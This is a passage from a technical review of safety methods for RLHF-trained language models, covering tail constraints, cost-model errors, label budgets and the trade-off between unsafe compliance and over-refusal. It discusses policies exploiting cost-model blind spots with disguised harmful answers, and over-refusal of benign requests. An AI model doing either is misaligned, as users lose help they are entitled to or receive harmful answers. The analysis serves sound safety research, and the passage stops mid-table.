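Choosing the share is harder. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find no generally accepted procedure and instead train one model whose risk level users can adjust. The choice affected results in their experiments with a 70-million-parameter model on a task aimed at reducing harm. A policy trained on the worst 10% of responses had a lower average cost in its worst 20% ($-8.48$) than one trained on the worst 90% ($-5.57$). These are cost-model scores, and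 they warn that such gains may be superficial.

Controlling the tail can also ruin performance. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) found this in simulated control tasks. In navigation tasks, policies from standard algorithms had CVaRs for the worst 10% of episodes between 4.4 and 18.2 times the safety budget. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints in a navigation task with many hazards, reward collapsed before the tail became safe. In two locomotion tasks, they brought the tail within budget without collapsing reward. They suggest that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. For language models, this would mean that tail limits cause the fewest refusals on topics where the policy already often gives safe, useful answers.

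*Stochastic dominance* compares two whole distributions instead of one number from each. Sort the costs of both policies and compare them rank by rank. The trained policy is safer in this sense if its cost is no higher at any rank. Suppose the reference policy's costs on the same prompts are

$$-5,\; -4,\; -3,\; -2,\; -1,\; +1,\; +2,\; +4,\; +5,\; +7.$$

The trained policy's average cost is 2.5 lower than the reference policy's, and its cost is lower at nine of the ten ranks. But its worst response has a cost of $+8$, compared with $+7$ for the reference policy's worst response, so dominance does not hold.

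### RAD

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use this comparison in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) had already used dominance to compare preferred and rejected responses, and RAD applies it to harm costs. Write $Q(s)$ for the cost at rank $s$, where $s$ runs from 0 for the safest response to 1 for the most harmful. RAD requires

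$$\int_0^1 w(s)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(s) - Q_\pi(s)\big)^+\,ds \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(s)$ determine which ranks count most. Equal weights count all ranks alike. CVaR weights count only the worst share, and VaR weights concentrate on one rank. Other choices, called linear, power, exponential and Wang, rise gradually towards the harmful end.

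The formula ignores ranks where the trained policy is worse than the reference policy, so improvements at some ranks can again compensate for greater harm at others. With equal weights, the example's improvement is 2.6, which would satisfy $\kappa = 2$ even though the worst response has become more harmful. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the improvement is zero and the policy fails the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee the full improvement $\kappa$ only if no rank gets worse, a condition they say is typically almost met by the end of training.

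Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, which RAD derives in three steps:

1. Sample responses from both policies, score them with the cost model, and compute the costs $q_i$ at a fixed set of ranks.
2. Calculate how much the constraint would improve if each of the trained policy's $q_i$ fell slightly. A smoothed matching of the two distributions, called entropic optimal transport, makes this calculation stable.
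3. Add to each response's reward a credit for every $q_i$ that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to the weight and the improvement from step 2, and multiplied by $\lambda$.

A low-cost response receives every credit, and a very harmful one receives few. With CVaR weights, all responses outside the worst fraction get the same credit, so training does not reward making them safer. The derivation also omits a division by the density of costs at each rank. Because costs are usually sparse in the tail, this gives the worst ranks less influence than the exact formula would.

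### Results for RAD

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each weighting, using three random seeds and a worst share of 10% for CVaR and VaR. The second column of the table shows the share of responses that the cost model used in training scored as safe, which was 93% for *Safe RLHF*. The last three columns compare the responses with *Safe RLHF*'s on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

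| Weighting | Scored safe | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
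| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

CVaR weighting did best according to the cost model, but its 3.7-point lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between seeds. Power weighting had the clearest lead on HarmBench. VaR weighting had the lowest share of safe responses and the widest spread, perhaps because it puts so little weight on the most harmful ranks.

By the cost model's scores, the CVaR policy had a less harmful tail than *Safe RLHF* but a higher average cost, as its training signal would suggest. The CVaR, VaR and linear weightings were all less helpful than *Safe RLHF*, with lower win rates under the training reward model. The other four weightings were about level with it. Chittepu and colleagues didn't test whether the policies refused benign requests.

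The gap between 97% and 93% may partly reflect a stricter requirement. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa = 10$ for RAD and an average limit of $-10$ for *Safe RLHF*, because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. The two requirements are similar with equal weights, but with CVaR weights the worst 10% of responses have to improve by 10, which could be much harder.

### Harm that never enters the tail

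All these methods identify the worst responses by their estimated costs. Suppose one of the two responses scored $-4$ in the opening example is a disguised harmful answer with a true cost of $+9$, and training replaces the two positively scored responses with refusals that cost $-2$. RePO's penalty falls to zero and the measured CVaR for the worst 10% falls from $+8$ to $-2$, but the true CVaR is $+9$.

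Caution about rare bad outcomes is different from caution about a wrong cost model. The variance penalty in HC-RLHF also doesn't protect against a wrong cost model, and RePO can make the resulting errors harder to contain. In the cleaning-products example, an ordinary cost penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$ above 2.67 favours the refusal over the disguised harmful answer, whose estimated cost is $-0.5$. RePO ignores differences between costs below zero, so the harmful answer scores highest at any $\lambda$.

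Tail constraints still help when the cost model underestimates harm but gets the sign right. Noisy labels can cause such underestimates. For example, a response that 60% of annotators call harmful might get a cost of only 0.4. If the constraint limits average cost, one mildly safe response can offset that harmful one. RePO penalises the harmful response regardless, but CVaR might exclude it from the tail if enough other responses have higher costs.

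They could also work well with a pessimistic cost, which can raise a doubtful answer's cost above zero. The table uses the ensemble example again, but adds 0.7 times the spread to each average cost. For each answer, it shows the multiplier above which the policy prefers a refusal.

| Answer | Reward | Pessimistic cost | Ordinary penalty | RePO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, unfamiliar field | 2 | −0.16 | 1.1 | Never |
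| Disguised harmful | 4 | +0.20 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Disguised harmful, shared blind spot | 4 | −0.43 | 2.7 | Never |

With RePO's penalty, a multiplier above 20 stops the harmful answer in the second row and keeps the sound one. No multiplier does both with the ordinary penalty. This advantage depends on careful tuning, because if the developer adds one full spread instead of 0.7, the sound answer's cost becomes $+0.2$, and the policy refuses that question too once $\lambda$ exceeds 10. None of the experiments with RePO or RAD used an ensemble, so this combination is untested. It also would not stop the answer in the last row, because every member of the ensemble scores that answer as safe.

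## Correcting the cost model instead of distrusting it

Pessimistic costs and tail constraints work around a cost model's errors without correcting them. A developer could instead improve the scores themselves. The argument for this is that pessimism leads to users being refused because the developer knows too little. If a policy refuses to discuss fumes from an unusual pottery glaze because the cost model was trained on few such answers, it will keep refusing, even though a few dozen labels might be enough to show whether those answers are harmful.

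More accurate cost estimates also stop harmful answers with less loss of helpfulness. In the cleaning-products example, if the disguised harmful answer has an estimated cost of $-0.5$, no multiplier $\lambda$ makes the sound answer score highest. Correcting that estimate to the true cost of $+3$ makes the sound answer score highest for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2.

Annotators can't label a harm they don't recognise. If a careful-sounding warning fools them, another thousand labels only strengthen the cost model's prediction that such warnings are safe. This is the usual objection to correcting the cost model with more labels, but it also applies to most pessimistic methods, because ensembles and error bounds depend on the same labels. A uniform margin does allow for unknown errors, but it causes many refusals.

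### The complaint about ranking

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025) makes the most direct case for replacing the cost model. It argues that the *Safe RLHF* cost model reacts to trigger words instead of meaning. On a scale where scores above 0.5 mean unsafe, that model gave 0.72 to an explanation of how deepfakes work and how to detect them, and 0.60 to an explanation of how forensic investigators find poison. The replacement model, called CS-RLHF like the overall method, gave them 0.01 and 0.02.

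The researchers also blame the ranking part of the loss. A comparison between two harmless responses still pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. Five responses have five safety labels but ten possible comparisons. In a worked example, they fix the better response's cost at $C_1 = -0.9$ and find that this imbalance pushes the other safe response's cost to about $+0.1$, on the unsafe side of zero.

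But this isn't the loss that Dai and colleagues used. In theirs, every comparison brings a safety term for each of its two responses, so the labels keep pace. For the same pair of responses, the best-fitting cost then satisfies

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad C_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}C_1 = -0.45,$$

however many comparisons there are. A further calculation in the paper gives a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model orders correctly, but it puts the safer response where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the two swapped back, the loss is about 0.44. Ranking could still distort costs when labels are noisy, but neither calculation shows it.

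### Absolute labels

The CS-RLHF cost model is a plain classifier that outputs a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompt-response pairs labelled safe or unsafe, including many harmless responses that contain alarming words.

Their annotators marked any response that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent. In one example, a user asks how citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information past surveillance, and the response suggests secret codes, hidden messages in art and the Tor browser. Annotators labelled the response unsafe, and the new cost model scored it at 0.994. A policy trained on such scores could learn to refuse novelists, so the labelling rule can bring back some of the over-refusal that removing trigger words was supposed to fix.

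### What the audits measured

To compare the two cost models, the researchers ran both on responses to 1,000 test prompts, and experts checked the responses that each cost model rated safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Rated safe | Confirmed by experts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* policy | *Safe RLHF* | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* policy | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
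| CS-RLHF policy | *Safe RLHF* | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |
| CS-RLHF policy | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |

The two cost models are about equally reliable when they label a response safe. The new model uses that label far more often, so it avoids flagging many good answers but also passes more harmful ones. Among the CS-RLHF policy's responses, it passes 56 harmful ones, compared with 13 for the other model. Policies learn to exploit this kind of error, and the models' similar precision doesn't reveal the increase.

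The XSTest audit is easy to misread as a measure of over-refusal. Both policies answered the benchmark's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and each cost model then judged the answers. With $a$ correct non-refusals on safe prompts and $b$ correct refusals on unsafe ones, the score is

$$0.7 \times \frac{a}{250} + 0.3 \times \frac{b}{200}.$$

| Judge | Score on *Safe RLHF* responses ($a$, $b$) | Score on CS-RLHF responses ($a$, $b$) |
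|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* cost model | 0.07 (18, 14) | 0.32 (86, 51) |
| CS-RLHF cost model | 0.91 (225, 187) | 0.96 (241, 193) |
| Human | 0.89 (221, 179) | 0.92 (225, 191) |

The scores measure how the judges rate responses. The *Safe RLHF* cost model flags almost everything, so its $b$ would be near 200 if $b$ counted flagged responses. Its $b$ is 14, which suggests that $b$ counts refusals the cost model rated safe. If so, a more lenient judge raises both terms, and a cost model's score should match the human score instead of reaching 1. The CS-RLHF cost model scores above the human judges because it approved 16 more of its own policy's answers to safe prompts than they did.

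Taken at face value, the human row shows that the *Safe RLHF* policy properly answered 221 of the 250 safe prompts and the CS-RLHF policy 225, so the old cost model's false alarms don't seem to have made its policy refuse much more often.

The old cost model may also be better than its measured accuracy suggests. On 1,000 examples from *Safe RLHF*'s own test data, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the model flagged all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. *Safe RLHF* had reported far higher accuracy for its cost models. An upward shift in the model's scores relative to the zero threshold, perhaps caused by a different model version or prompt format, would produce many false alarms and no misses. If that is what happened, moving the threshold would correct many of these errors without new labels. The new classifier, retrained on *Safe RLHF*'s training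 data, reached 97% accuracy on the same examples, with 22 false alarms and 8 misses.

### What "certifiable" rests on

CS-RLHF also drops the adaptive multiplier and trains the policy with a fixed penalty on the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big).$$

By the theorem, if average rewards can't exceed $R$ and $\lambda \ge R/\varepsilon$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit $d$ by at most $\varepsilon$. A policy further over the limit would lose more than $R$ to the penalty and end up with a negative total, while a policy within the limit loses nothing. The proof assumes that the compliant policy's average reward isn't negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R$, the condition becomes $\lambda \ge 2R/\varepsilon$.

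The experiments used $\lambda = 20$. If $R = 5$, the guarantee then allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 0.25, or 0.5 without the assumption about negative rewards, on a scale of only 0 to 1. A larger $\lambda$ would tighten this bound, but helpfulness already dropped markedly at $\lambda = 30$. The limit is also loose. If $d$ is 0.5, the paper's dividing line between safe and unsafe, a policy can satisfy it with half its responses scored 1 and half scored 0.

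The certificate therefore covers the average of the cost model's own scores at the exact optimum of training. It does not account for sampling error, as HC-RLHF does, or for errors in the cost model, as Latham and Moharrami's margin does.

A related result applies to individual responses when the system picks the best of several candidates. If any candidate is within the limit, the chosen one exceeds that limit by at most $\varepsilon$, again according to the cost model. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for *Safe RLHF*.

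The experiments support the method better than the certificate does. The researchers trained policies with each combination of cost model and objective and tested them on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. They also evaluated the policies with WildGuard, which was not used in training.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
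| *Safe RLHF* | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 points. Surprisingly, the policy trained against the over-flagging cost model gave more harmful answers. This may be because false alarms narrow the gap in cost between harmless and harmful answers, so training favors the harmless ones less strongly.

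### Pessimism on top of an overestimate

Pessimism makes a cost model worse if the model reacts to trigger words, because it raises costs that are already too high. The table uses invented scores for such a model, with one spread added for caution.

| Response | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Spread | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| How to kill a Python process | 2 | −1 | +0.3 | 0.8 | +1.1 |
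| Harmful answer in mild words | 4 | +3 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

Pessimism lowers the $\lambda$ above which the policy refuses the Python question from 0.87 to 0.67. With or without pessimism, the policy still gives the harmful answer until $\lambda$ reaches 8, because the cost model underestimates its harm with little uncertainty. On the 1,000 test examples above, the old cost model missed no harmful responses, so pessimism could only have made it reject some of the 44 safe responses it still accepted.

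### Raising only the costs of known violations

A cost model can also get the signs right and still underestimate the average cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this happens when true costs have a long upper tail, as in robot navigation, where one collision tends to lead to others. A model fitted to rankings and labels orders the costs correctly but makes their distribution too symmetric, which lowers the average.

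Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width $\delta$ above the threshold. For a trajectory labelled unsafe, the usual loss term $-\log\sigma(C)$ becomes $-\log\sigma(C - \delta)$. At $C = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, this increases the upward push on the cost from 0.38 to 0.62. The dead zone should cause less over-refusal than a constraint margin, because it acts directly only on examples labelled unsafe, while a margin in effect raises every cost.

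During policy training, annotators label a small batch of the current policy's behaviour. Li and colleagues retrain the cost model on these labels and adjust $\delta$ until the predicted share of violations matches the labelled share. Matching shares is a weak check because equal numbers of missed violations and false alarms cancel out.

In two simulated navigation tasks, the policies reached the following results.

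| Cost model | Goal task, return | Goal task, true cost (limit 20) | Button task, return | Button task, true cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Rankings and labels, as in *Safe RLHF* | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| Dead zone and online labels | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |

Without the online labels, the true cost in the Goal task was 22.70, still over the limit. A dead zone of 2 instead of 1 made the policy too conservative. Li and colleagues also tried simply tightening the limit for the ordinary cost model, which reduced true cost but gave a worse trade-off with return.

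A small test with Llama-3.2-1B on *Safe RLHF* data also favored the method. Its harmlessness win rate was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for *Safe RLHF*, and helpfulness was about the same. The method assumes that the labels are correct, so it does not correct for harmful responses that annotators marked safe.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine which scores to replace. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model to predict which of two responses is better and to estimate how unlike its training data each pair is. The method keeps the model's prediction for familiar pairs and sends unfamiliar ones to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model. It doesn't send pairs there merely because they are close calls, since a better judge may not settle a question people disagree on.

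The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known answers, and on its safety portion.

| Pairs sent to the judge | All, by uncertainty | All, at random | Safety, by uncertainty | Safety, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
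| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Choosing by uncertainty clearly beat choosing at random overall, but on safety, random choice did better at the two larger budgets. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, choosing by uncertainty did slightly better on safety, 92.7% against 91.6%. DeepSeek-R1 was barely more accurate than the small model on safety in either benchmark, so routing could gain little. Routing might help more with a stronger judge.

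Routing a quarter of the RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds, compared with 107 for none and 1,113 for all. When Xu and colleagues used the method in policy training, routing 18.3% of pairs raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Routing a similar share at random raised it to 28.5%. None of these runs had a harm limit.

A good judge of harm costs would separate answers that a penalty cannot. In the ensemble example, a penalty of one spread blocks both the disguised harmful answer and the sound answer from an unfamiliar field. A judge who knew the true costs would return $+3$ for the harmful answer and $-1$ for the sound one, so only the harmful answer would fail. The harmful answer in the shared blind spot would never reach the judge, because its spread is only 0.1.

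### The price of labels

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) report labeling costs for a comparable task, detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A human label cost \$0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about \$0.001. At the human price, 2,500 labels like those behind the CS-RLHF cost model would cost about \$208, though judging a long answer about chemistry takes more time and skill than judging a comment.

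For three of the four base models tested, a classifier trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost \$28, beat one trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost \$316. But classifiers trained on model-generated labels tended to make more of their errors with high confidence. The share of errors with confidence above 0.90 was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2 labels, and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5 labels. A system that forwards only low-confidence cases for review would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by classifiers trained on model-generated labels.

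The wording of the labelling task also changed how much the labels depended on trigger words. GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare when it answered a single question about hostility. When it answered two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, the figure fell to 34%, close to the human rate. But on border control, GPT-5.2 flagged far more comments than people did under either wording, and so did Qwen3.5 when it answered the two questions.

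Picking the most uncertain examples for labelling has limited benefit. Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable advantage over random choice, possibly because they had already filtered the comments by topic. In *TRACE* (2026), uncertainty-based selection needed 300 labels instead of 400 to reach the same quality, but the task was a different one, attributing failures in systems that humans and AI control together.

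### When to label and when to penalise

According to *RewardUQ*, uncertainty can be used to steer the policy away from doubtful responses and to choose what to label. Both uses depend on the same uncertainty estimate, and Hahami and colleagues stress that pessimism is only as informative as that estimate. They recommend training on how strongly annotators preferred a response, because otherwise a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label.

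Labelling is better than a penalty when the doubt comes from scarce data, a labeller can recognise the harm, and the topic will come up again. The pottery-glaze question meets all three conditions. Labels on a few dozen answers would help every later user who asks about it, while a penalty would deny each of them an answer. A penalty makes more sense when annotators disagree about what counts as harm, when nobody available can judge the response, or when the policy has to train before labels arrive. A developer can also penalise doubtful responses for one round of training, have people label them, and drop the penalty where the labels show it was unnecessary.

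Neither a penalty nor uncertainty-based selection finds the cost model's confident mistakes, so some of the labelling budget should go to responses drawn at random from the current policy. If 2% of responses are harmful answers that the cost model confidently rates safe, labelling 150 random responses has a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that the labeller can see the harm.

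## Unsafe compliance prevented against benign requests refused

Every trained policy has an *operating point*, whether the developer adds a penalty, tightens a limit or buys more labels. This point is the policy's rate of unsafe compliance on harmful requests, paired with its rate of over-refusal on benign ones. Nearly every method has a caution setting that moves the point, so a fair study of two methods has to compare the curves that their settings trace. A developer choosing a setting has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

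### Operating curves

To draw a curve, researchers train the policy at several levels of caution and plot the unsafe compliance and over-refusal rates for each. They vary the number of spreads $k$ for an ensemble, the confidence level for HC-RLHF, the size $m$ of a uniform margin, and the share or weight of the worst responses for a tail constraint. At a given over-refusal rate, the method with less unsafe compliance is better.

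One point per method usually can't settle the question. The table gives invented results for an ensemble and a single cost model.

| Policy | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Single cost model, limit of zero | 1% | 10% |
| Ensemble, $k=1$ | 4% | 5% |
| Single cost model with a margin, possibility A | 4% | 3% |
| Single cost model with a margin, possibility B | 4% | 8% |

A study that reports only the top two rows might conclude that the ensemble makes the policy safer. Under possibility A, a single cost model with a stricter limit would have done better than the ensemble of five. Under possibility B, the ensemble does separate harmful answers from sound ones. The curves can also cross, so that one method is better at 1% over-refusal and worse at 5%.

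If no setting gives exactly 4%, researchers can interpolate between two policies, because sending each request to one of them at random gives rates on the straight line between their operating points. Random refusal is also a useful minimum standard. Refusing half of all requests at random would cut the single cost model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 5% but raise its over-refusal from 1% to 50.5%.

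When one model is worse on both rates, a single point for each model is enough to rank them. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful prompts and refused 11.12% of benign ones, while Airavata complied with 11.70% and refused 40.70%. Llama-3-8B is therefore better on these two errors, however they are weighted. Most pairs are harder to rank. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security and public-safety requests, found that no model had both harmful compliance below 15% and over-refusal below 2%. Solar Open had low harmful compliance but the highest over-refusal, about 19%, and several other Korean models had the opposite pattern. With only one point per model, we can't tell whether Solar Open could have refused fewer benign requests without complying with more harmful ones.

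Comparisons between methods also depend on the strength at which the methods are applied. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to make it refuse more. At higher strengths, the model refused more prompts, both harmful and benign. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed at high ones. A comparison only at high strength would therefore miss most of the difference between a selective vector and an indiscriminate one.

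### The exchange rate

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. A more cautious setting cuts unsafe compliance from 10% to 5% and raises over-refusal from 2% to 3%.

- Of the 10,000 harmful requests, 500 fewer get an unsafe answer.
- Of the 990,000 benign requests, 9,900 more get a needless refusal.

The change pays only if one unsafe answer is at least $9{,}900/500 = 19.8$ times as bad as one needless refusal. In general, if a share $h$ of requests is harmful, over-refusal rises by $\Delta O$ and unsafe compliance falls by $\Delta U$, the break-even severity is

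$$s^* = \frac{1-h}{h}\cdot\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta U}.$$

The table uses an invented operating curve for this example. Each row is one step towards more caution, and the last three columns give that step's break-even severity for different shares of harmful requests.

| Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance | 0.1% harmful | 1% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 18% → 10% | 125 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
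| 2% → 3% | 10% → 5% | 200 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| 3% → 5% | 5% → 3% | 999 | 99 | 9 |
| 5% → 10% | 3% → 2% | 4,995 | 495 | 45 |

If an unsafe answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best choice among the same trained policies depends on what share of users' requests are harmful. If 1% are harmful, the developer should stop increasing caution at 3% over-refusal. If 10% are harmful, the most cautious setting is justified. If only 0.1% are harmful, even the first increase in caution isn't justified.

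Each step also refuses more benign requests per harmful answer blocked than the one before, because the easiest harmful answers to block are blocked first. A developer who looks only at the total change can miss this. When 1% of requests are harmful, going from 1% to 10% over-refusal breaks even at a severity of about 56, but the last step alone breaks even only at 495.

Based on the rates in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the move from the plain model to claude.ai would break even at a severity of about 7 for Fable 5.1 and 37 for Sonnet 5 if 1% of requests were harmful and Anthropic's test prompts resembled actual use. Both assumptions are doubtful, because companies rarely publish what share of requests are harmful and test prompts tend to be harder than ordinary requests.

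Any score that combines the two errors implies how bad one is relative to the other, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. The XSTest score in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses weights of 0.7 for safe prompts and 0.3 for unsafe ones. These weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests, so the ratio depends on the mix of prompts. On XSTest's own mix, the score treats an unsafe answer as about half as bad as a needless refusal, which looks lenient. On traffic with 1% harmful requests, the same weights make an unsafe answer 42 times as bad as a needless refusal.

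### The case for strict and lenient settings

The harm from an unsafe answer depends on how much it adds to what the user could already do. An answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could be millions of times as bad as a needless refusal, and no plausible rise in over-refusal would outweigh preventing a few such answers. Instructions that appear on the first page of search results add much less. A strict setting also makes sense when harm is irreversible, or when attackers make up an unusually large share of users.

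Attackers can also retry, which weakens the case for a small reduction in unsafe compliance. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests come from 1,000 people who each try ten times, with independent results. At 10% unsafe compliance, 651 people succeed at least once, and at 5%, 401 do. The stricter setting stops 250 more people, so the 9,900 extra refusals are justified only if helping one such person is at least 39.6 times as bad as a needless refusal.

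The case for leniency depends on how much harm a refusal does. Someone who is refused help with a spreadsheet formula will rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may go ahead without an answer. An average over all users also hides the fact that refusals tend to fall on the same people, such as nurses, security researchers and novelists, who can run into them every day.

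These arguments support using different settings for different topics. A developer could use a strict limit for biological weapons and a lenient one for household chemicals, each with its own multiplier. A single limit would be too loose for biological weapons or too tight for household chemicals.

### Experiments that vary caution

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare pessimistic cost estimates in constrained RLHF by measuring both unsafe compliance and over-refusal at several levels of caution. The closest studies cover only part of this comparison.

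Some papers vary the caution setting but score the results with learned models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared a penalty weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. With the lower weights, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts moved below the harm threshold. At 30 all of them did, but many safe answers also lost reward. The paper gives no refusal rate for either setting, so the loss could reflect refusals or just blander answers. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) varied the cost limit and found that a looser limit raised both reward and cost, as the theory predicts. It measured both with the released *Safe RLHF* scorers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* also plots each response's reward against its cost, using scorers the researchers trained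 themselves.

Other studies measure both errors over a range of settings, but for methods without a cost model. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared their own method, Suan, with DPO and a safety-focused variant called SafeDPO, all of which train on preference pairs. They trained Llama-3.1 with each method at the same series of $\beta$ values, then measured attack success, over-refusal and answer quality. Throughout the range, the models trained with Suan over-refused less and gave more helpful answers than those trained with the other two methods.

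Using the same $\beta$ doesn't make the comparison fair, however, because $\beta$ scales the preference signal in DPO but weights a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy in Suan. The sweep also left out SafeDPO's safety margin, which is closer to a caution setting. DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest methods across the models tested, so part of Suan's advantage on over-refusal could come from a less cautious operating point. Comparing the methods' safety at equal over-refusal rates would show whether Suan still has an advantage.

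The *Suan* experiment also shows why two rates aren't always enough to judge a model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's answers became so poor that Cherednichenko and Klypa considered its attack success rate uninformative. A model that writes nonsense neither helps an attacker nor refuses benign requests, so it could look excellent on an operating curve.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* comes closer to a fair test because it varies the caution of the baseline. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful, benign and borderline examples, and reduced the weight on the harmful ones from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. At 0.5, the model answered more borderline requests on most benchmarks, but its scores on two safety tests fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. A method that edits the training gradients instead reduced over-refusal by a similar amount overall and kept the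 scores at 0.95 and 0.98. Its benefit therefore can't come simply from making the model less cautious about harm, which a comparison with a single baseline setting couldn't rule out.

Two models can also match closely in safety by chance, which makes their over-refusal rates easier to compare. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about written safety rules, and one experiment removed the general rules. For Qwen3-14B, the safety score on jailbreaks was 94.15 with the general rules and 94.11 without them, while over-refusal was 14.07% with them and 18.67% without. The paper's comparison with other methods is harder to interpret because it reports only one result per method, and the methods differ in both safety and over-refusal.

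A study can also limit over-refusal during training instead of matching it afterwards. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trained steering vectors to strengthen refusal of harmful prompts under an explicit limit on false refusals, which had its own multiplier. In a run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, false refusals started above the limit, and the rising multiplier corrected them over about 150 steps. Safety then improved only as far as the limits allowed. Researchers could train an ensemble and a single cost model under the same limit on false refusals, then compare unsafe compliance directly.

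Some methods reduce both errors, so justifying them doesn't require an exchange rate between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained one model to answer and another to comment on its drafts. The answering model earned a reward only if its response was safe and not an over-refusal. Unsafe responses fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one set of adversarial prompts, and over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that adding an ordinary safeguard model reduced unsafe responses but increased over-refusal, most of all in systems that had refused little before. The choice of caution setting matters more for a policy that already refuses only 2% of benign requests, because it has much less room to improve both rates than a baseline with 45.3% over-refusal.

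### The methods side by side

The table lists what each method covers and where it should cause extra refusals. The refusal column is a prediction based on how the methods work, because no study has measured where these refusals occur.

| Method | Error covered | Error missed | Caution setting | Where extra refusals should fall | Both rates measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
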